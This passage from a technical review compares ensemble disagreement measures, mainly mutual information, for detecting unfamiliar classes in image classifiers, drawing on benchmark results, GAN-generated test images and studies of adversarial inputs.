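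Hofman and colleagues tested one set of networks and changed only the measure, replacing the score with its equivalents under two other losses. The Brier version is the label-wise variance described earlier. The zero–one version measures how often, and by how much, the members give a higher probability to a class other than the ensemble's first choice.

| Unfamiliar images | The score | Brier | Zero–one |
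|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (networks trained on CIFAR-10) | 90.1% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| House numbers (networks trained on CIFAR-10) | 94.8% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| SSB-hard (networks trained on ImageNet) | 71.7% | 70.5% | 66.3% |
| NINCO (networks trained on ImageNet) | 84.9% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| Textures (networks trained on ImageNet) | 82.5% | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| iNaturalist (networks trained on ImageNet) | 81.5% | 78.5% | 75.3% |

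The zero–one version does badly because it is zero whenever all the members choose the same class. That happens for most images, familiar or not, so the measure can't rank them. The Brier version stays within one point of the score on CIFAR-10 but falls up to six points behind on ImageNet, probably because variance gives little weight to improbable classes. With 1,000 classes, much of the useful disagreement may be about classes that each get only a small probability. The dependence on probability that Wimmer and colleagues criticise in mutual information may therefore be an advantage here.

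Gillis and colleagues found that giving those classes too much weight also causes problems. They trained last-layer ensembles, which have several output layers on top of one shared network, with images of house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs. They proposed a measure that uses only the two most probable classes. It compares the gap between their average probabilities with how much the ensemble members vary on them, so uncertainty is high when the gap is small or the variation is large.

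With five output layers, Gillis and colleagues' measure had an AUROC of 94.1%, and mutual information differed from it by no more than the variation between training runs. Pairwise KL divergence was clearly worse by FPR@95, at 25.6% compared with 17.3% for the new measure. With 100 output layers, the AUROC of KL divergence fell to 89.1%, while the new measure and a bounded form of pairwise divergence stayed near 92%. Gillis and colleagues attribute this drop to KL divergence having no upper limit, which lets disagreement about very improbable classes dominate. When they combined last-layer ensembles with dropout, their measure beat mutual information and both pairwise measures by about two points. They present it as a complement to such measures that needs less computation, not as a replacement. Mutual information was not the best measure of disagreement in these tests, but it was not especially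 bad either.

### Pretrained and shared networks

The ImageNet ensembles in *probly* also provide a test with pretrained networks. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in fine-tuning. Their score still detected distant classes four points better than a single network did, so fine-tuning from a shared start left some useful disagreement among the members. For similar classes, the improvement was only 0.6 points.

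Separate fine-tuning may not have been necessary for this. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution over parameters around a single trained network and samples from it. The score from these samples had AUROCs of 78.5% and 82.1%, about the same as the deep ensemble's 78.3% and 82.0%. The ensemble's ten networks all start from the same point, so they may cover little more than the region around it. This explanation is untested because the benchmark includes no ImageNet ensemble trained from separate random starts.

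Sharing weights throughout training did more damage. Hofman and colleagues tested a version in which the members share the whole network except for the last layer:

| AUROC of the score | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, distant | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full networks | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| BatchEnsemble | 75.1% | 76.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Ten last layers on one network | 68.1% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 49.8% |

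On CIFAR-10, the ten last layers detected new classes no better than chance. If the shared features are fixed, training a last layer is a convex problem, so different starting points can't lead to separate local minima. The ten layers then tend towards the same solution, and any remaining disagreement comes mostly from when training happened to stop. Gillis and colleagues got good results with last-layer ensembles, so this outcome isn't inevitable, but they used different data and training methods.

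### Measuring density instead of disagreement

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method by Mukhoti and others, tries to separate novelty from ambiguity with one network. Hofman and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Train a classifier with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between inputs. Together with connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, this helps the features to preserve distances between images.
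2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of the training images in each class.
3. For a new image with features $z$, use the negative log density as the measure of novelty:

$$U(x)=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^K \pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

4. Use the entropy of the network's prediction to measure ambiguity.

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of class $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of its features. An image that looks equally like a cat and a dog produces a high-entropy prediction, but its features may lie in a region with many training images. An otter's features may lie far from those of all training images, even if the network classifies it as a cat with high confidence. DDU can therefore detect the otter without a high-entropy prediction or differences between networks' predictions.

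On CIFAR-10, DDU used only one network and did about as well as the ten-member ensemble's score. On ImageNet, it was two points worse for distant classes and ten points worse for similar ones. DDU's density estimate can't distinguish an otter from a cat if the network gives them the same features, which is more likely when new classes resemble the familiar ones. An ensemble has a slightly better chance of distinguishing them because its members may learn different features.

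### New classes and blurred familiar ones

These benchmarks can't show whether the score responds to class or to appearance, because all their unfamiliar images belong to new classes. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) includes a test that varies both, using ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and adding blurred versions of both datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a blurred CIFAR-10 image has a familiar class but a new appearance, while a sharp CIFAR-100 image has a new class but a similar appearance.

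The study compares groups of measures. One group measures disagreement and includes the score, its reverse form and pairwise divergence. Another measures the uncertainty of the predictions themselves, as average member entropy does. The study averages each AUROC over a group and several losses, so none is a result for the score alone.

| Training data | Group of measures | Familiar classes, blurred | New classes, sharp | New classes, blurred |
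|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Disagreement | 87.8% | 90.1% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Predictive uncertainty | 84.4% | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Disagreement | 77.6% | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Predictive uncertainty | 71.4% | 79.4% | 88.0% |

A measure of semantic novelty should respond strongly to new classes and weakly to blur, but disagreement did not. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it was almost five AUROC points better at separating blurred familiar images from sharp ones than at separating new classes from familiar ones. Predictive uncertainty was better at detecting new classes than at detecting blur in both cases, by about seven and eight points. New classes that were also blurred had the highest AUROC throughout, as we would expect if class and appearance both contribute.

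Disagreement was also worse than predictive uncertainty at detecting images of house numbers. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 74.0%, compared with 84.9% for predictive uncertainty. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference was only about one point.

These figures depend on the strength of the blur, since a mild blur would be harder to detect with any measure. But the strength was the same for both groups of measures, so it can't explain why one group responded relatively more to blur and the other to new classes. This difference is the most direct evidence against using measures like the score to find new classes while ignoring changes in appearance.

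*From Risk to Uncertainty* attributes the result to images from new classes having no true label probabilities for the networks to approximate, whereas a blurred image of a cat still does. This explains why disagreement isn't guaranteed to work on new classes, but not why it should do worse than predictive uncertainty. It could do worse because unsure members limit the score, which would fit the larger gap on CIFAR-100, where networks have more classes to be unsure about. The study doesn't test this explanation.

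A third group of measures estimates total uncertainty, as ensemble entropy does. This group was within 3.4 points of the best group on every pair of datasets, including those with house numbers, so the study recommends it when one doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

### Ambiguous familiar images

In theory, mutual information should improve most on entropy when many familiar images are ambiguous, because entropy wrongly flags those images as novel. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are poor tests of this advantage because few of their images are ambiguous.

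*From Risk to Uncertainty* randomly shuffled some of the training labels to add noise, though it used these networks to detect mistakes on familiar images, not new classes. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, disagreement and predictive uncertainty were about equally good at detecting mistakes, with AUROCs of 94.7% and 94.5%. With noisy labels, the AUROCs fell to 74.4% and 81.0%. Disagreement's fell further, as expected of a measure that excludes uncertainty due to noise. This exclusion is a drawback for detecting mistakes but could be an advantage for detecting new classes, where not every noisy image should be flagged.

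For this to work, the members have to learn which images are ambiguous. If the training data include many smudged digits, half of them labelled 1 and half labelled 7, each network can learn to give both labels 50%, and the score for a similar smudge will be close to zero. If all the training digits are clear, the networks aren't trained to agree on smudged ones. One may label a smudge 1 and another may label it 7, which gives a high score to an image from a familiar class.

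Kirsch found high scores for the noisy digits of Dirty-MNIST, which fits this account because his networks had trained only on ordinary MNIST. A fairer test of the score's main advantage would also include ambiguous digits in the training data. DDU's developers made ambiguous digits to check whether a method can tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

### Training networks to disagree

If networks disagree too little on new classes, they could be trained to disagree more. Doing this without any examples of new classes has had mixed results. As we saw, the conflictual loss improved detection on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, and repulsion between outputs brought small gains. The *probly* benchmark tested another method, Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles, which rewards networks for large weights as long as they still fit the training data. This is meant to keep predictions accurate on familiar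 images and make them diverge elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the score from these ensembles had an AUROC of 87.9% for similar classes and 91.4% for distant ones, below the 90.1% and 92.8% for ordinary ensembles.

Such methods can increase disagreement in general, but detection requires more disagreement on new classes than on familiar ones.

Ţifrea and colleagues instead train ensemble members to disagree on unlabelled data that contain novel classes. Suppose a wildlife camera has taken thousands of unlabelled photos, mostly of familiar animals but some of otters. Training networks to disagree on all the photos need not ruin their predictions for cats, because the labelled cats in the training set push those predictions back towards agreement. The training set has no labelled otters, so disagreement on otters can persist. The difficulty is stopping before the networks also learn to disagree on the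 familiar animals in the photos.

This gives the networks information that an ordinary ensemble doesn't have. The comparison is therefore uneven, because the other methods have to detect new classes without having seen any images of them. The approach suits someone who can collect a batch of unlabelled images before deciding which are new, but it is less suited to a medical device that must respond immediately to the first patient with an unfamiliar disease. Networks that have learned to disagree about one new class, such as otters, also may not disagree about another, such as badgers.

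### Why the results conflict

A small example shows how two fair tests can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a classifier has three classes, 80% of familiar images are clear and 20% are ambiguous. Clear images have an ensemble entropy of 0.05 nats and a score of 0.005, and ambiguous ones have an ensemble entropy of 0.69 and a score of 0.010. The new class is otters, which may affect the networks in either of two ways:

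| Effect of otters on the networks | Ensemble entropy | Score | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly confident members contradict each other | 0.50 | 0.200 | 80% | 100% |
| All members become unsure | 1.00 | 0.008 | 100% | 80% |

In the first case, entropy ranks ambiguous familiar images above the otters, while the score ranks everything correctly. In the second case, the score ranks ambiguous images above the otters, while entropy ranks everything correctly. The familiar images and the formulas are the same in both cases.

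The results thus depend heavily on how confident the networks are on new classes. Xia and Bouganis's networks were mostly unsure about new images, and the score did badly except on ImageNet-O, where people had selected images that produce confident predictions. The copied sentences in machine translation were also confident mistakes. Confidence may also help explain why disagreement trailed predictive uncertainty by about one point with networks trained on CIFAR-10 but by seven to eleven points with networks trained on CIFAR-100, because a network choosing among 100 classes can be unsure about many more of them.

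The measures perform similarly when new classes closely resemble familiar ones. On Near-ImageNet-200, the AUROCs of the score, ensemble entropy and average member entropy were all between 77.9% and 79.8%. If the networks have learned no features that distinguish wolves from dogs, they will all confidently classify a wolf as a dog, so both entropy and the score will be low. Performance can differ more when the new classes are less similar to familiar ones. On iNaturalist, the AUROC gap between average member entropy and the score grew to almost ten percentage points.

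Subtracting average member entropy can improve the score more when more of the familiar images are ambiguous. In the example, if no familiar images were ambiguous, entropy would produce no false alarms. Both measures would then separate familiar animals from otters perfectly, whichever effect the otters had, and the score would have no advantage. Standard benchmarks are close to this situation because they mostly contain clear photographs of one object. On these benchmarks, the subtraction removes few false alarms and often removes a useful sign of novelty.

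## Experiments that generate images by raising or lowering the score

The tests so far compute scores for existing images. Mukhoti and colleagues instead trained image generators to produce images with high or low scores. They wanted harder test sets, because researchers had chosen the usual pairs of datasets somewhat arbitrarily and the best detectors already separated them almost perfectly. For example, Vision Transformers pretrained on a very large image collection reached an AUROC above 99.5% at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

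Mukhoti and colleagues call images of new classes "near OOD" if they look like the training data and "far OOD" if they don't. They call images with covariate shift "shifted". The study generates near-OOD and shifted images, so it needs measures of both visual similarity and similarity of meaning. For meaning, it uses ensemble mutual information, based on the information-gain argument.

### The measure of visual similarity

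For appearance, Mukhoti and colleagues use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which they chose because it agrees well with human judgement. It passes two images through a pretrained network and compares the features at several layers:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\big\lVert f^l(x_1)-f^l(x_2)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f^l(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's feature grid. Despite the name, a higher value means the images are less similar. The formula is a squared Euclidean distance, although the text calls it a cosine distance. The two agree, up to a factor of two, only if the feature vector at each position has length one.

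### The two loss functions

Both generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ produces images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. For near-OOD images, the generator starts from random numbers $z$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{near}}=\mathbb E_z\big[\ln(1-D(G(z)))\big]+\lambda_p\,\mathbb E_{x,z}\big[d(x,G(z))\big]-\lambda_s\,\mathbb E_z\big[s(G(z))\big]$$

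where $x$ is a training image and $s$ is the score from an ensemble whose parameters stay fixed. The generator can lower the first term by making the discriminator mistake its images for real ones. It can lower the second by staying visually close to the training images, and the third by making the ensemble members disagree. The weights $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ set how much each of the added terms counts.

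The generator can trade these aims against each other. Suppose $\lambda_s=2$ and the discriminator gives an image a 50% chance of being real. Raising the score by 0.5 nats lowers the loss by 1, as much as raising the discriminator's estimate to 82% would. A less realistic image can therefore have a lower loss if the ensemble members disagree more about it.

If $x$ and $z$ are independent, as the formula suggests, the average squared distance to the training images in the visual term is a constant plus the squared distance to their average features. An image can then do well on this term without resembling any particular training image.

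For shifted images, the generator is a Pix2Pix model, which turns one image into another. It takes a training image $x$ along with the random numbers, and the signs of the added terms are reversed:

$$L_{\text{shift}}=\mathbb E_{x,z}\big[\ln(1-D(x,G(x,z)))\big]-\lambda_p\,\mathbb E_{x,z}\big[d(x,G(x,z))\big]+\lambda_s\,\mathbb E_{x,z}\big[s(G(x,z))\big]$$

This generator is trained to change how the image looks while keeping the ensemble members in agreement. Mukhoti and colleagues chose $\lambda_p=2$ and $\lambda_s=1$. For near-OOD images, they fixed $\lambda_p$ at 1, trained generators with values of $\lambda_s$ from 0.5 to 3, and pooled the results.

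### Which scores count as novel

They then discarded near-OOD images whose scores were too low or too high. They set the lower limit to reduce overlap with real validation images, and set the upper limit 0.4 higher to exclude images that no longer looked like the training data. The table compares the accepted ranges with the ceiling of $\ln M$, assuming natural logarithms.

| Training data | Members | Accepted scores | Ceiling | Range as a share of the ceiling |
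|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.1–0.5 | 1.39 | 7–36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.2–0.6 | 1.79 | 11–33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.4–0.8 | 1.79 | 22–45% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 0.4–0.8 | 1.10 | 36–73% |

The same range therefore requires more disagreement on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, relative to the maximum possible for the ensemble. With only three members, the range also excludes the strongest possible disagreement. An image passes with a score of 0.64 when all three members are certain and one contradicts the other two, but fails with a score of 1.10 when each is certain of a different class.

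The members also differ in architecture. The ImageNet ensemble, for example, consists of a ResNet-18, a MobileNet-v3-Large and an EfficientNet-B0. Mukhoti and colleagues mixed architectures to get more varied predictions and higher scores. But as we saw, architectures can differ in how confident they typically are, and part of the score may reflect that.

### Checking the generated images

Mukhoti and colleagues checked the meaning of the CIFAR-10 images by classifying them with a separate ensemble with the same six architectures. Its predictions broadly matched the original labels for shifted images but were mostly wrong for near-OOD ones. But wrong predictions are only weak evidence of a new meaning, because networks also misclassify noise and damaged photos of cats.

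To check appearance, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distribution of network features in two sets of images and was not used in training. By this measure, the near-OOD images were much closer to CIFAR-10 than images of house numbers are, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100 is. The shifted images were far from CIFAR-10, although some standard corruptions were further away. So the evidence that the generators controlled appearance is better than the evidence that they controlled meaning.

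Networks' confidence on shifted images also casts doubt on whether those images kept their meaning. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, it was between 50% and 56% for single networks, against averages of 12% to 18% on the standard corruptions at full strength. If overconfidence caused the whole gap, these networks classified at most about half of the shifted images correctly. Either the images had lost much of their meaning or the networks could no longer recognise it.

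Mukhoti and colleagues expected this, writing that lowering the score should lead to "inaccurate but confident" predictions. They found the same overconfidence on ImageNet, where one Vision Transformer had a calibration error of 3.6% on ordinary validation images and 26.2% on shifted ones. Such images are a demanding test of calibration, but they undermine the use of a low score as a sign of preserved meaning. If a transformed dog makes every member confidently predict "cat", the score is close to zero, which is the result the generator is designed to produce.

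### How well ensembles detected the images

The near-OOD images were harder to detect than the usual test sets. The table gives AUROCs for ensembles of five DenseNet-121s, all trained on the same dataset.

| Training data | House numbers | The other CIFAR dataset | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 91.4% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 82.9% | 62.3% |

These detectors used ensemble entropy rather than the score, so the results show how well entropy in one ensemble detects images that made another ensemble disagree. Mukhoti and colleagues did not report the corresponding AUROCs for the score, which would have helped show whether five new networks also disagreed about the generated images. If they did, the disagreement would owe less to peculiarities of the networks that guided the generator. Entropy can't show this because it doesn't isolate disagreement.

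The published version of the study compares generated ImageNet images with four sets of real ones, using 32 combinations of architecture and detector. Mukhoti and colleagues say that only Species, a dataset of species photographs, was harder to detect than the generated images. Species was harder in all 32 combinations, but ImageNet-O was also slightly harder in five of the 12 that used convolutional networks. With ensembles of the Vision Transformer ViT-L/16, the AUROC was 95.8% for ImageNet-O, 88.6% for the generated images and 77.3% for Species. Real photographs can therefore be much harder to detect than images optimised for disagreement.

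### Whether the images have a new meaning

The near-OOD images count as novel partly because their scores are high, so they cannot test whether a high score indicates a new class. The generator raised the score, and the filter then selected images by that score. This procedure would accept an image of a dog in fog as semantically different if it made the ensemble members disagree enough.

Many of the images don't show a new kind of object. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the ImageNet images contain patches of the original class in an odd order, which makes them unrecognisable. They argue that an OOD image need not show a real object, as long as it is semantically unlike the training data but visually similar to it. This is reasonable for a general test of OOD detection, since we want a classifier to flag a scrambled dog. But a scrambled dog doesn't belong to an unseen class the way an otter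 does, and a detector that flags one may miss the other.

Optimising an image can also raise the score without visibly changing what the image shows. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose two linear classifiers each give a photo of a cat an 88% probability of "cat" rather than "dog", and their weights differ by 0.1 for every number. A person would still see the same cat if each number changed by 0.03. But if each change is in the direction that increases the difference between the classifiers' outputs, together the changes can add 4.6 to one classifier's logit difference and subtract 4.6 from the other's. The classifiers' probabilities for "cat" then become 99.9% and 7%, and the score rises from zero to 0.56 nats, which is inside the accepted range for CIFAR-10.

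Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a network, exploit the same accumulation of small changes, even though deep networks are not linear. The near-OOD images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the discriminator and the visual term make the generator's task harder and the scrambled patches are plainly visible. The shared problem is that the optimisation rewards disagreement whatever its cause.

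### Adversarial inputs and mutual information

Mutual information can rise without a new class even when nobody optimises the image to raise it. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits and measured mutual information with MC-dropout instead of an ensemble. They blended some pairs pixel by pixel, which superimposes two faint digits. They also blended the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, which gives a plausible digit halfway between the two. Entropy rose for both kinds of blend wherever the digit was ambiguous, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the pixel blends.

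Smith and Gal regard this as a success because the pixel blends are unlike natural digits, whereas the autoencoder's digits are only ambiguous. They are right for general OOD detection, but for semantic novelty the peak is a false alarm, because a 3 superimposed on an 8 is not a new kind of symbol.

They also found the opposite failure when they searched the autoencoder's codes. In some regions, which they call "holes", nonsense images received confident predictions, including one classified as a 2. Combining several dropout networks with different starting points removed some of these holes. A generator trained to lower the score can move towards any that remain.

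Their evidence on adversarial examples is less reliable. They made adversarial versions of cat and dog photographs and tried to distinguish them from ordinary and noisy ones. Mutual information achieved AUROCs of 53% to 73%, depending on the attack. Entropy from the same dropout network did worse than chance, at 5% to 48%, because the attacks tend to make predictions confident. Taken at face value, these results mean mutual information rose for many altered photographs even though a person would still see a cat or a dog.

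In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues dispute the result. They re-examined several studies that had reported robust Bayesian networks, including Smith and Gal's, and attributed the favourable findings to implementation errors. They also attacked networks trained with four Bayesian methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The attack repeatedly changes the image by a small step along the sign of the gradient, keeping it within a fixed distance of the original.

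These attacks also broke the detection of unseen classes. With digits as the familiar data and clothing as the unfamiliar, or CIFAR-10 as the familiar and house numbers as the unfamiliar, the networks rejected mainly familiar images. Feng and colleagues reject inputs by total entropy, so this isn't direct evidence about mutual information. But an attacker can use gradients to change mutual information just as easily, as Mukhoti and colleagues do with their generators. Sampling the posterior more accurately did not protect the networks.

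### Evidence that the images are useful

The generated images might still be a good benchmark if they rank detectors in the same order as real images do, and on ImageNet they largely did. Ensemble entropy had the highest AUROC for all six architectures on all five test sets, real or generated. On every test set in Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison, including the generated one, energy was a better detector than the largest logit for the two smaller Vision Transformers and a worse one for the other four architectures.

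The rankings of architectures were less stable. Among ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 came fifth of six at detecting house numbers but first at detecting generated images. The ranking on CIFAR-100, whose classes are more similar to those in CIFAR-10, was closer to the ranking on generated images. We might expect this if the generated images resemble CIFAR-100 images more than house numbers.

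Agreement between rankings supports Mukhoti and colleagues' claim that generated images can help compare detectors when no suitable real set is available. It provides little evidence about meaning, because a detector that responds well to anything unusual could rank first on both new classes and scrambled patches.

The images also helped as training data. In outlier exposure, a classifier is trained on its ordinary training set and on a set of outliers. For the outliers, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives all classes equal probability. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with different outliers. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

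| Outliers in training | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| House numbers | – | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | – | 83.1% |
| Generated images | 87.0% | 81.7% | 84.4% |

The generated images gave the largest gains, but accuracy on familiar classes fell by 0.7 points. They were also more varied than the other outliers, because they were derived from 100 classes instead of ten. Tiny-ImageNet did about as well when Mukhoti and colleagues added it as a source of outliers. On photographs of places, for example, the AUROC was 71.2% without outliers, 75.7% with Tiny-ImageNet and 75.8% with the generated images.

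Matching real outliers without collecting any is a practical achievement. But the study doesn't show what the score contributed, because it doesn't compare these images with images from the same generator trained without the score, or with randomly rearranged patches of training images. Scrambled patches may be useful outliers no matter how they are produced.

### Defining novelty without an ensemble

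A test set for the score needs a definition of novelty that doesn't depend on the score. People can inspect the images, as Bitterwolf et al. did for NINCO in *In or Out?* (2023) because images of familiar classes had distorted the results on existing OOD sets. But inspection takes a lot of work, and it gives a yes-or-no answer when novelty may be a matter of degree.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the degree of semantic and appearance shift with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same feature space. They wrote pairs of descriptions that differ only in object or only in style, and used them to learn a rotation that splits CLIP's features into one half for semantics and one for appearance. They measure a test image's semantic and appearance shifts by its distance to the nearest training image in the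 corresponding half. They divided each kind of shift into eight levels, giving 64 subsets of the ImageNet-21K photographs.

Long and colleagues found that, for most of the detectors they tried, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest and changed much less with appearance. Many detectors also responded to extreme changes in appearance when tested on images from a text-to-image generator, in styles such as papercut. Generated images with little semantic shift were easier to detect than comparable real ones, which Long and colleagues attribute to differences between generated and real images. Any generated test set may contain such differences, including Mukhoti and colleagues', although detection on that set was not easy.

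Newer generators can also produce near-OOD images more directly. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a diffusion model to change what training images show while keeping their incidental look. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, training with these outliers gave an AUROC of 88.4% for detecting similar but unfamiliar classes.

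Even with better images, researchers still have to choose what counts as different. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that "semantic shift" is still vaguely defined and that some benchmarks contain OOD images no detector could realistically find. In their experiments, the choice of OOD images affected the results more than the choice of detection method did. The 64 CLIP subsets would allow a direct test of whether ensemble mutual information rises with semantic distance when appearance stays at the same level. The detectors in that benchmark's main comparison all used a single ResNet-50, so there was no disagreement between ensemble members to measure.
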